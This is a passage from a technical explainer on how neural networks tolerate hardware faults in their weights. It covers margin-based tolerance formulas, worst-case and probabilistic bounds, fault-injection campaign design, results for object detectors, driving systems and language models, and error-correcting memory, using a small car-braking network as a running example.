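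|δ| < m / (|xᵢ| × |a − b|)

For h₁ the difference a − b is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and for h₂ it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. At x = (1, 2) the weight 0.25 can therefore fall by up to 0.35 before the car stops braking, while the weight 0.75 can rise by up to about 1.17. Falls in the weight 0.75 do no harm at all, since h₂ favours continuing. (*Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* gives this formula with a slip, printing the weight itself where the input xᵢ belongs.)

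With both formulas, an engineer can check all 64 single-bit flips in the 8-bit version of the network, which has eight weights. At x = (1, 2), only five flips change the decision, and they are in the top bits of the weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. Top-bit flips in −0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 do not change it, and those in 0.75 and 0.9 widen the margin.

In a deeper network, the effect of a hidden weight runs through many paths, and writing out the formula by hand is hopeless. The usual substitute is the derivative of the margin with respect to the weight, which the software that trained the network can calculate:

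change in margin ≈ δ × ∂m/∂w

The tolerance is then roughly m divided by the size of the derivative. This estimate works for small errors but can be badly wrong for large ones. At x = (2, 1) the second hidden neuron is off, with a sum of −0.25. A tiny change in its weight of 0.75 has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the estimated tolerance is infinite. But if the top exponent bit of that weight flips in the 32-bit format, the weight becomes about 2.55 × 10³⁸. The neuron switches on and the continue score reaches 2.3 × 10³⁸, higher than the braking score of 1.5 × 10³⁸, so the car does not brake.

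ReLU can also hide an enormous error. The same flip changes the weight −0.5 to about −1.7 × 10³⁸, so the neuron outputs 0, and the margin at x = (1, 2) rises to 1.0. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry in general terms. ReLU passes on a positive error in full, however large, but a negative error can at most reduce the neuron's output to zero.

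### Masking in larger networks

Piuri worked out the conditions for masking in networks with a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If the neuron's sum lies well inside a flat part, even a large error in the sum may barely change the output. The designer chooses the largest acceptable output error, finds the sum at which the output would be off by that much, and checks that the faulty sum does not cross it. In the steep part, the faulty sum has a limit on each side, and both limits are close to the correct sum.

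This suggests training a network so that its neurons operate mostly on the flat parts. Piuri accepts that this helps but notes that training takes longer, the weights need more precision, and the network takes longer to run. This training also gives only statistical assurance, because an error could still exceed the limits.

Piuri then simulated faults in small networks that sorted patterns into six classes. Some had only as many neurons as the task needed, and others had up to about twice as many. An error in a single weight had very little effect, and errors in a few weights had little. A wrong output from a single neuron often caused misclassification, even in the networks with extra neurons. Piuri concluded that neural networks are not "completely intrinsically fault tolerant".

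The finding about single weights is encouraging, but it depends on the errors Piuri chose. These were additive errors and fixed values in a network whose neuron outputs ranged from −1 to +1, and none resembled a weight of 10³⁸. Piuri's warning about large errors in digital hardware also applies here.

Retraining the network might also let the remaining weights compensate for a fault. Piuri wrote the requirement as a set of linear equations. If a layer has H neurons and one fails, each neuron in the next layer has H − 1 useful incoming weights left to adjust. These weights must satisfy one equation for each input pattern, so if there are more patterns than adjustable weights, there is generally no exact solution.

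In the braking network, if h₁ is stuck at 0, both scores are multiples of h₂, so the decision depends only on which of h₂'s two output weights is larger. The decision is therefore the same at (1, 2), where the network should brake, and at (−1, 2), where it should continue, and no adjustment of the output weights can make it correct at both.

In Piuri's larger simulated networks, repeated training removed almost all of the effect of weight errors but left noticeable errors after neuron faults. It helped least with faults in the output layer, where no later weights can compensate. Even where retraining works, a car cannot do it between camera frames.

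### Worst-case bounds

An engineer can calculate, without examining each fault, how many faults a network is certain to tolerate. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui do this in *When Neurons Fail* for networks that receive no further training. They assume the application needs an output within ε of some target function, and the fault-free network achieves a smaller error ε′. Faults can therefore add up to ε − ε′ of error.

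Consider one hidden layer whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. A crashed neuron outputs 0, so it changes the final output by at most the size of its outgoing weight. If w_max is the largest of these weights, the network can certainly lose N neurons when

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and a largest weight of 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. A network that only just meets its requirement may fail after losing one. The bound is therefore higher for networks with more neurons than they need and many small weights. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that a larger number would not be safe without further information about the network, because the crashed neurons might all have the largest weight and all be fully active on the same input.

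They then allow a faulty neuron to send arbitrary values, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. This needs a further assumption, that some limit λ applies to the faulty value. Otherwise a single neuron could outweigh all the others together. An error can grow in each layer it passes through. If a layer has N healthy neurons, its largest incoming weight is w_max and the steepest slope of its activation function is K, then in the worst case it multiplies the error by

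G = K × N × w_max

The bound multiplies these factors across all later layers and adds up the contributions of all faulty neurons. It also covers faulty weights, because the worst effect of a faulty weight is the same as that of an error in the neuron whose signal it carries.

The assumptions exclude some common cases. ReLU has a maximum slope of 1, but its output has no upper limit, so the theorems as stated do not cover it. An 8-bit format limits how wrong a weight can be, which helps in choosing a value for λ, but the limit for the 32-bit format is far too high to be useful.

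Even where the assumptions hold, the bound becomes too loose for a deep network. If each layer has 100 neurons, a largest weight of 0.2 and a slope of 1, then G is 20. An error of 0.01 could grow to 0.2 after one layer and to 4 after two. With a margin of 0.7, the bound therefore guarantees nothing after two layers, and over ten layers it grows by a factor of about 10¹³. The error in a real network would probably grow far less, because few weights are as large as the largest one, and positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If typical weights are around 0.1 with random signs, an error spread over 100 neurons stays roughly the same size from layer to layer.

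The cancellation occurs even in the braking network. Losing h₂ at x = (1, 2) raises the margin from 0.7 to 1.0, but the loss still counts as damage in a bound based on the sizes of the weights. In general, such bounds are useful for networks with one or two layers after the fault, or for those designed to keep G at or below 1. For other deep networks, a failure to prove safety is almost no evidence that the network is unsafe.

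*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) starts from the margin instead of a target function. It bounds how fast the output can change as the weights change, then uses that bound and the margin to derive a minimum size for any weight change that alters the decision, including changes spread over several layers. This generalizes the tolerance condition. As with that condition, smaller changes cannot alter the decision, while larger ones may or may not.

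Zhang and colleagues avoid the looseness with BFAVerifier, an exact method for networks with integer weights. The user specifies a region of inputs, and the tool checks whether any permitted bit flip in any one parameter can change the decision anywhere in that region. It first replaces the parameter with an interval that contains all its faulty values. For the weight 0.8, single flips give values from −0.48 to 1.12. If the decision is safe for the whole interval, that parameter needs no further checking. Otherwise the result is still unknown, because the interval also contains values that no flip produces, and the tool passes the case to an exact optimisation program.

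Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method for solving it can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their experiments used networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, which is small for a network that processes camera images. Checking one fault at one input takes a single run of the network. The problem is hard because the calculation must cover every input in a region, which is already hard for a network without faults.

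### Random faults

A worst-case bound ignores how likely each combination of faults is. For random hardware faults, an engineer would rather know how likely a harmful error is. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p, and treats a crash as a special kind of weight fault.

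Calculating the average error is NP-hard, even approximately. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. The integers become the inputs of a small network that outputs 1 only if the inputs it receives add up to zero. Random crashes remove inputs, so every subset of the list has some chance of remaining. A method that could calculate the average error would therefore reveal whether a suitable subset exists. Trying every combination of crashes takes 2ⁿ runs for n neurons, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

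El-Mhamdi and colleagues get around this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a known point by its slopes there. Let dᵢ be the change in the output when neuron i crashes, as estimated from the slope. Then

mean error ≈ p × Σdᵢ

variance ≈ p × Σdᵢ²

The mean and variance both take about as long to calculate as a single run of the network. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability of a large error, because the chance of being at least t away from the mean is at most the variance divided by t².

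In the braking network at x = (1, 2), a crash of h₁ changes the margin by −1.0 and a crash of h₂ changes it by +0.3. If each crashes with probability p = 0.001, the mean change is −0.0007 and the variance is 0.00109. The chance of losing the whole margin of 0.7 is at most about 0.0022. This bound is about twice the true chance, which is about 0.001 because the decision changes when h₁ crashes. A worst-case analysis would show only that one crash can be enough to change the decision.

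The method needs more assumptions for larger networks. The crash probability should be no more than about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and each layer should have at least about 100 neurons. The activation function must be smooth, and neighbouring neurons must compute similar things, so that a wider layer is a finer version of a narrow one (the "continuous limit" of the title). Under these conditions, the variance is inversely proportional to the width of the layer. If the output depends on only one neuron, adding others that do nothing does not reduce the variance.

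El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that the expansion fails for ReLU because ReLU has a corner at zero. The braking network avoids this problem only because the crashes happen after the last ReLU. The method also fails for flips in exponent bits, because such a fault is rare but not small.

In a test on small sigmoid networks, the variance formula was good at comparing networks trained with different rates of dropout, a technique that removes neurons at random during training so that the network learns to manage without them. The formula ranked 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24.8% or more for a worst-case bound. The formula for the mean did worst, at 40.8%, so only the variance is a sensible guide to which network is more robust.

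Bacellar and colleagues calculate the effect of random bit flips directly, without assuming that the errors are small. If every bit flips independently with a small probability p, a score computed from B-bit integer weights with scale factor S has an expected squared error of roughly

p × S² × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σhᵢ²

For the brake score at x = (1, 2), this comes to about 4.4p with 8-bit weights, and the top bits account for three-quarters of it. In the 32-bit format it is about 10⁷⁷p, nearly all from the top exponent bits. Integers are far more robust on this measure. The formula leaves out faults that affect several bits together, and Bacellar and colleagues caution that such faults can distort a whole layer more often than independent flips would.

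Expected squared error is a poor guide to how often the car makes the wrong decision. At x = (1, 2), 5 of the 64 possible flips change the decision in the 8-bit network. In the 32-bit network, 11 of 256 do, and a twelfth makes both scores infinite, leaving a tie. At the same flip rate per bit, the 32-bit network is a little over twice as likely to fail at this input, a much smaller gap than the 76 powers of ten in expected squared error. The two flips that cause almost all of the squared error turn the weights 0.8 and 0.6 into enormous positive numbers, and the car still brakes, as it should. But with the weight 0.6 corrupted this way, it would also brake at x = (−1, 2), where the object is moving away.

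## Injecting weight faults and measuring their effect

When a network is too large for an exact calculation, engineers can deliberately put faults into its weights, run it and record what happens. This is called fault injection, and a planned series of runs is called a campaign. Clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, suggests injecting faults into individual weights as a proxy for hardware faults, to find out what fraction of failures lead to safe behaviour. Clause 8.6 explains that this is worth doing because the hardware that runs AI software suffers random failures like any other hardware. It refers analysts to the existing fault models in IEC 61508-2 and Part 11 of ISO 26262.

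### The steps of a campaign

The engineer first decides which type of fault to inject, which weights and bits it can affect, how long it lasts, which inputs to use and what counts as a failure. The network then processes all the inputs without any fault, and the engineer stores these "golden" outputs as a reference. A program then changes one weight, runs the same inputs, compares the outputs with the reference, and restores the weight before injecting the next fault. If the weight weren't restored, faults would accumulate and nobody could tell which one caused a failure.

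Each injected fault falls into one of three classes. A fault is masked if the output still meets the criterion. It causes silent data corruption if the output is wrong and nothing signals a problem. It is detected if the program crashes, stops responding or produces a value such as "not a number", which a simple check can catch.

These classes are based on whether the faulty network's output matches the healthy network's, not on whether it is correct. If both networks miss a pedestrian, the campaign records the fault as masked. A fault that happens to correct a mistake counts as corruption under a strict comparison.

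The 8-bit braking network is small enough for a complete campaign: running all 64 bit flips at three inputs takes 192 runs.

| Input | Flips that change the decision | Flips that leave a tie |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 of 64 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 6 of 64 | 0 |

The decision changes in 13 of the 192 runs, or 6.8%. Six different flips cause all 13 changes, so 9.4% of the possible faults change the decision on at least one input. The 6.8% figure is the chance that a random fault changes the decision on a random input. The 9.4% figure is more informative for a weight that stays corrupted through a whole drive, because the network will process many inputs with the same fault.

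The failure criterion can affect the result more than the choice of denominator. At (1, 2), all 64 flips change at least one score, so counting any change in the output as a failure gives a rate of 100%, while counting only changed decisions gives 8%. Ties also need a rule, and it is better to write it before seeing the results.

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review whose current version covers 220 articles up to March 2024, distinguishes three ways to inject faults: exposing the finished system to radiation, emulating faults on the target hardware, and corrupting data while the software runs on any available computer. The last is by far the cheapest, and most of the results below come from it. The review leaves out studies that only consider weights in memories with error-correcting codes, because such a memory would normally repair a single flipped bit before the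 network read it. Results from flipping single bits in weights therefore apply to systems where that protection is absent or has failed.

### How many faults to inject

Testing every fault is rarely possible. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) tests a classifier of handwritten digits with about 3.3 million weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which gives 210 million faults. Testing every fault on the 37 images used, at 47 milliseconds per image, would take one processor about eleven and a half years.

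They tested a random sample instead. If a share p of all N faults is harmful, the share found in a random sample of n faults will usually lie within a margin e of p, where

e = t × √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The factor t sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The last fraction corrects for sampling without replacement, since a sample that included every fault would have no error. Solving for n gives the usual formula for planning a campaign:

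n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

The engineer doesn't know p in advance and normally sets it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The table shows the result for a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence.

| Possible faults N | Injections n |
|---|---|
| 27,648 | 7,128 |
| 153,600 | 9,039 |
| 3,276,800 | 9,576 |
| 680,605,696 | 9,604 |

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues counted the single-bit fault sites in a driving network with 21 million weights, and the last row uses their count. That row has over 200 times as many sites as the row above but needs only 28 more injections. Similarly, an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a city.

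Sampling so few sites can miss rare harmful faults. Suppose all 9,604 injections turn out to be harmless. If a share f of the sites is harmful, the chance of missing them every time is (1 − f)⁹⁶⁰⁴, which falls to 5% only when f reaches about 0.03%. The result is therefore still compatible with a failure rate near 0.03%, or about 210,000 harmful sites out of 680,605,696. If only 1,000 sites were harmful, the campaign would have a 1.4% chance of hitting at least one of them.

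Zero failures in n injections rules out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million therefore takes about three million injections without a failure, and the driving network could still contain up to about 680 harmful sites. The formula for n is meant for estimating roughly what share of faults is harmful, not for finding rare harmful faults.

The margin of error also covers only the choice of faults. Ruospo and colleagues used seven images for their second network, an object detector, because fewer images left time for more injections. Another seven images could give a different rate, and running more injections on the same seven would not reveal this.

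### Sampling by layer, bit and value

A purely random sample can include too few faults from a small but sensitive part of the network. In the digit classifier, one layer contains 98% of the weights. A random sample of 9,604 faults from the whole network would include only about seven in the first layer, which receives the input image. Ruospo and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample of about 9,000 to 9,600 faults for each layer.

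Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The engineer divides the faults into groups, measures a failure rate p̂ₖ in each group k, and combines the rates according to the share Wₖ of all faults that each group contains:

p̂ = Σ Wₖ p̂ₖ

Bit position is an obvious way to divide faults in 32-bit weights. If half of the flips in the top exponent bit are harmful and all others are harmless, the overall rate of harmful flips is 1/64, or about 1.6%. An engineer who knew which group mattered could put every injection there and estimate this rate as precisely as uniform sampling would, with about 1/63 as many injections. In practice the engineer only suspects which group matters, so the other groups need some injections too.

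Even for one bit position, the effect of a flip depends on the stored value. Flipping the top exponent bit makes a weight of 0.9 enormous but a weight of 3 almost exactly zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to choose the sample. For each layer and bit position, it uses a regression tree to divide the range of stored values into at most about 15 intervals, within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. A regression tree repeatedly splits a range where the quantity of interest changes most.

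Each interval then gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how far a flip moves the values in it. The number of injections in the interval is proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values that fall in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, and so do those with a score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess. The program calculates all this from the numbers alone, before it runs the network with any fault. It then injects the faults, counts a failure whenever the top-ranked class changes, and combines the intervals with the weighted sum above.

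Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an earlier method that samples by layer and bit but not by value. Both aimed for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. These are the results for weight faults:

| Network | Earlier method | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 injections; 14 h 34 min | 79,426 injections; 1 h 30 min |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 injections; 34 h 27 min | 62,063 injections; 1 h 55 min |
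| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 injections; 100 h 55 min | 48,465 injections; 15 h 46 min |

The average saving is a factor of 11.2. It rises to 44.9 for faults in activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, because activations vary more than weights.

The evidence that the smaller samples are accurate is stronger for activations than for weights. For activations, Bires and colleagues could inject all 9,437,184 faults in the smallest network, and TreeFI came within the target margin using 34,934. For weights, they could only compare TreeFI with other sampling methods, and the average difference was at most 0.044 percentage points. The scoring rule can also understate uncertainty. When they made the score jump sharply between low and high risk, most settings missed the target margin for at least one layer and bit. And since TreeFI estimates an average rate with fewer injections,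 a test that finds no harmful faults can still miss rare harmful sites.

### Image classifiers and object detectors

Ruospo and colleagues called a fault unsafe if it changed the top-ranked digit or moved the network's confidence in that digit by more than 5%. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. Faults in the sign and fraction bits either had no effect or shifted the confidence slightly. The convolutional layers had about 50% more unsafe faults than the later, fully connected layers. Earlier work on transient faults had found the opposite, and Ruospo and colleagues suggest that a permanent fault near the input disturbs all the features that later layers depend on.

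This pattern did not carry over to the object detector, a small version of the widely used YOLO, where only the first layer stood out. The choice of image mattered as well. One picture of several overlapping horses produced far more unsafe results than the others, and with a fault present the network reported a single sheep. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that each network needs its own analysis and that even an update to the weights could change the result. (These percentages are not directly comparable with those for bit flips, since half of all stuck-at faults change nothing.)

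Object detectors need a more careful failure criterion than classifiers, because they can report many objects in one image and a fault may affect only some of them. The usual score, average precision, pools the detected objects from all images, ranks them by the network's confidence, and measures how many are correct as one goes down the list. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) shows that this score can overstate or understate the danger.

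This score can exaggerate the effect of a fault. Suppose a detector correctly finds all five objects in each of 100 images, and a fault then adds 200 false objects to one image, all with very high confidence. The list is ranked by confidence, so the false objects go to the top, and by the point where the list includes half of the real objects, only 250 of its 450 entries are correct. The score drops sharply although the other 99 images are perfect. If the false objects had very low confidence, they would go to the bottom of the list and hardly affect the score, even if they made a car brake.

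Qutub and colleagues counted the images in which a fault silently changed the number of false or missed objects. They tested three detectors on street scenes and everyday photographs, using 1,000 images from each data set and 50,000 random single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers. On one set of street scenes, weight faults reduced the YOLOv3 detector's average precision from 89.4% to 34.4% but corrupted only about 3% of the images. For Faster R-CNN, another detector, weight faults changed average precision by at most 0.8% but corrupted 1.5% to 1.8% of the images. In those images, Faster R-CNN lost 10% to 30% of the objects it had previously found.

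Across all the detectors, weight faults corrupted 1.5% to 4.2% of images and neuron faults 0.4% to 1.8%, so weight faults did harm about twice as often. But in YOLOv3's corrupted images, neuron faults removed more of the correct detections, 41% to 47% compared with 21% to 23% for weight faults.

In a second experiment, Qutub and colleagues studied permanent faults over time by running YOLOv3 on a 126-frame video with 1,000 stuck-at-1 faults in exponent bits. They rescaled the results to represent all 32 bits. A brief false detection may not matter, since a car usually tracks objects over several frames, so they counted a false object only if it occupied an area in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames (half a second of video). By this criterion, 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of neuron faults created lasting "ghost" objects. Most of the ghosts from weight faults were large, with 2.9% of weight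 faults producing ghosts that covered more than 15% of the image.

The 3% comes almost entirely from one bit. When a weight's top exponent bit was stuck at 1, it produced a lasting ghost in 96% of cases, which alone contributes 3% when averaged over all 32 bits. A failure rate of a few per cent for random flips in 32-bit weights can therefore mean that faults are nearly always dangerous in one bit position and nearly always harmless in the other 31. That rate is weak evidence of how the same network would behave in an 8-bit format.

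Clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have shown low vulnerability to soft errors, which are transient hardware faults such as particle strikes. On average this fits the detector results, since more than 95% of random flips did no visible damage. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often faults occur:

failure rate = fault rate × share of faults that cause a failure

In the earlier example of a million cars, about 40 memory parts fail each year. If each failure were a random flip in a weight, a 3% rate would mean roughly one car a year with a lasting ghost object in its view. That rate would be intolerable with a thousand times more faults. The clause also suggests that analysis can identify the only vulnerable parts of a classifier. If Ruospo and colleagues are right, the results of that analysis could be out of date as soon as the developers ship new weights.

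### Driving systems in simulation

A wrong output from a network doesn't always cause an accident, because planning software, safety checks and the driver come after it. Schmedding and colleagues therefore injected faults into two complete driving systems in a simulator. One, Learning by Cheating (LBC), is a research system that drives without human help. The other, OpenPilot, is a driver-assistance product that supports more than 250 car models and hands control back to the driver when its checks find a problem.

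Each fault flipped two bits in a single weight, because common error-correcting memory can detect a double flip but not repair it. One campaign used 1,000 random sites. The other two used the 500 and the 50 weights that the Taylor criterion ranked as most important to the network's accuracy. In the main test, the car drove along a curved road in cloudy weather.

| Result, % of simulated drives | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 | Top 50 |
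|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC: accident | 0 | 5.9 | 12 | 14 |
| OpenPilot: hazard | 0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| OpenPilot: accident | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| OpenPilot: driver takes over | 0 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 18.3 |

A hazard here means following another car too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance. Every hazard in LBC ended in an accident, but very few did in OpenPilot, and Schmedding and colleagues attribute this mainly to the driver taking over. The OpenPilot result is reassuring only if real drivers react as the simulation assumes.

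Faults in important weights were also harder to notice. OpenPilot's most common alert, which appears when the planner can't find a feasible path, occurred in 19.8% of drives with random faults but only 4.0% of those with faults in the top 50 weights. Faults in the top 50 more often made the network produce a wrong path that looked feasible.

Only the random column estimates how often a random double flip leads to an accident, and for OpenPilot that estimate is based on a single accident in 1,000 drives. The top-50 column shows that dangerous sites exist and that a random campaign would seldom find them. Multiplying its percentages by a memory chip's fault rate would overstate the danger, because particles strike weights regardless of their importance.

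Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that deliberately chosen bit flips do far more harm than random ones (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026).

In a further test on LBC's important weights, single flips in exponent bits caused more hazards than double or triple flips. If the multiple flips could land anywhere in the weight, many would have missed the exponent, which may explain the difference.

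### Language models

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and uses each token as input for the next, so one wrong token can change the rest of an answer. The wording of an answer can also change without making it incorrect.

These two properties make the failure criterion especially important. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption, even a harmless synonym. They also measure task accuracy, which allows for different wording if the final answer is the same. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, report accuracy on thirteen tasks, including mathematics and programming. In both cases the fault-free model has to give the same output every time so that the engineer can tell a fault's effect from ordinary variation. Huang and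 colleagues therefore switch off the random choice of words that chatbots normally use.

The tool LLMFI can inject a fault at a chosen stage of generating an answer. The model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for reuse, then produces the first token, and then the rest one at a time. In tests on three openly available models, faults during prompt processing or the first token did more damage than later ones. Early layers could partly correct errors, as could models that send each token through only some of their parts. Errors tended to grow in layers that reduce the number of values passed on and shrink in layers that increase it. In the 16-bit floating-point format, faults in a few exponent bits again caused the worst results.

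The findings about stages apply most directly to faults that last for one step. A weight that is corrupt in memory before the prompt arrives affects every stage, including the sensitive early ones, and goes on to affect the next user's answer.

Chai and colleagues injected faults closer to the hardware, flipping bits in the registers that hold data for individual instructions of a graphics processor. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Their main campaign had 4,000 runs per model, with one to eight faults per run. This method can corrupt a memory address or a loop counter as well as a value in the model's calculations, so it can crash the program, which changing weights in software almost never does. They found that task difficulty, model size and model design all affected vulnerability, so it is risky to apply a rate measured on one model to another.

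*Rotated Robustness* describes a test on OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, in which each bit of the stored 8-bit weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. A trial could include as many as 300,000 flips, far more than properly working memory would produce. Most trials did limited damage, but in a few the model collapsed. When the flips from those trials were replayed one at a time, some single flips reproduced the collapse. Neither the 8-bit format nor the redundancy among so many parameters prevented this.

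Rare faults matter more for models that run in large data centres. If 100,000 memory parts each had the 100 FIT assumed earlier for a car's memory, they would have about 88 faults in a year of continuous use. A processor that returns slightly wrong numbers is harder to notice than one that crashes, so it can go on serving users. Injection experiments can estimate how often such numbers spoil an answer, but field measurements are needed to find how many processors in a real fleet produce them.

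### Faults in a real chip

A simulated flip changes only the bit the engineer selected, whereas a physical disturbance may change several bits or strike something other than a weight. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested this on a small commercial chip that runs neural networks. They placed a tiny coil just above the chip and sent single 160-nanosecond electromagnetic pulses.

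The researchers first searched for pulse positions and voltages that had an effect, then repeated the same pulse 256 times for each of three image classifiers. In each trial, the network classified 512 images. They sent the pulse either one second after the network began or one second before it began, while the chip was idle with the model already loaded.

| Result, % of trials | No change | Minor loss of accuracy | Collapse | Device failure |
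|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pulse during the run | 57 | under 1 | 24 | 19 |
| ResNet-18, pulse before the run | 68 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, pulse during the run | 48 | 3 | 31 | 19 |
| ResNet-50, pulse before the run | 54 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
| VGG-11, pulse during the run | 25 | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| VGG-11, pulse before the run | 36 | 23 | 29 | 12 |

In 18% to 31% of the trials, accuracy fell from above 70% to below 5% and stayed there until someone reloaded the model. The chip kept returning answers with no error message. The two ResNets almost always either worked normally or failed completely, which resembles the simulations where most flips have no effect and a few are disastrous.

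A campaign that only changes weights cannot reproduce device failures. In 12% to 40% of the trials, the chip stopped responding or reported an error and needed a power cycle to recover. An FMEA based only on wrong weights would leave out this failure mode, although it is the easiest one to detect.

When accuracy collapsed, Kučerák and colleagues could not determine whether the pulse had corrupted the weights, the instructions loaded with them, or settings such as scale factors, all of which a reload would restore. They recorded the full outputs for 22 of the collapses. In 12, the scores had reached the largest values the chip can represent, and the network gave the same answer for every image. In the other 10, the scores looked normal in size, but the network favoured a small set of answers. A check for extreme values could detect the first kind of collapse but would miss the second.

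The percentages are not estimates of how often such chips fail in service, because the researchers chose a sensitive spot and a voltage that produced many faults, and they used only one chip. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random points above the idle chip, only three (about 0.1%) caused a clear collapse. Natural radiation would also deposit its energy differently from a coil. Kučerák and colleagues expect other disturbances to produce the same four kinds of outcome, but they would need neutron-beam tests or records from devices in use to estimate how often any of them occurs.

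## Protecting weights and testing the protection

Once a fault-injection campaign has shown which weight faults are harmful, engineers can add a safeguard, inject the same faults again and compare the results. The usual measure of a detector is its diagnostic coverage, the rate of dangerous faults it detects divided by the rate of all dangerous faults. ISO 26262 grades coverage of 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high.

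### Error-correcting memory

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each block of memory. The common version, called SECDED, corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. Its check bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, counting from 1. Each check bit records whether a certain set of positions contains an even or odd number of ones. For example, the check bits at positions 1 and 2 both cover position 3, because 3 = 1 + 2.

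Suppose the braking network stores the weight 0.8 as the integer 80, with its top bit at position 3 of the block. If a particle flips that bit, the integer becomes −48 and the weight becomes −0.48. When the processor reads the weight, checks 1 and 2 fail. Their numbers add up to 3, so the memory circuit flips the bit at position 3 back. A further check bit covers the parity of the whole block, which changes after one flip but not after two. If this check passes while any of the others fail, the circuit reports a double error, but it can't identify which two bits are wrong.

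SECDED usually needs 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more memory. Graphics processors have 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, as Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *RangeGuard*. Sixteen check bits can form 65,536 patterns, and 272 of these each identify a single flipped bit. A large random error produces one of those 272 patterns about 0.4% of the time. The circuit then mistakes the error for a single flipped bit, changes that bit, and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

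In the stacked memory of modern graphics processors, one defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 processors, in which detected but uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times. That is about 3,400 FIT per processor, compared with the 100 FIT assumed earlier for a car's memory part. When they simulated 32-bit faults in memory with two layers of codes, the codes detected 99.996% of the faults and silently missed about 0.001%. With memory this well protected, a large fault usually halts the system, so the system needs a safe way to stop or recover.

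In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) avoid the halt by setting a weight to zero when SECDED finds a double error in it. They tested this on LeNet, a small classifier with 80,680 weights in a 16-bit fixed-point format, using MNIST handwritten digits and random bit flips. With one bit in ten flipped, accuracy was more than 300% higher than with SECDED alone, and the method used 47.5% more chip area. At that fault rate the average weight has 1.6 wrong bits, and the network with SECDED alone was no more accurate than chance. The experiment therefore shows little about ordinary memory, where double errors are rare.

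Replacing a faulty weight with zero is not always safe either. In the braking network at x = (1, 2), setting the weight 0.8 to zero makes the car continue instead of braking. Reloading the weight from a good copy takes longer but restores the right decision.

RangeGuard also repairs values only approximately. It divides the possible values into a few ranges and uses the 16 check bits to protect the range number of each value instead of its individual bits. If a fault moves a value into another range, the circuit replaces it with a typical value from the original range. Ko and colleagues tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two Llama language models on multiple-choice questions, all with 16-bit floating-point numbers. They injected a mixture of faults affecting 1 to 32 bits, in both weights and activations. Without protection, accuracy dropped sharply when about one bit in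 10⁸ was flipped for ResNet-50 and one in 10¹⁰ for the language models. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed close to normal up to one flipped bit in 10⁷ for ResNet-50 and the larger Llama model, and one in 10⁶ for the smaller one. In a simulation of a graphics processor, the extra step slowed programs by 0.008% on average.

The method ignores changes within a range. One example map in the paper uses only the exponent and puts every magnitude below 2 in the same range, so with that map the method would ignore a change from 0.8 to −0.48.

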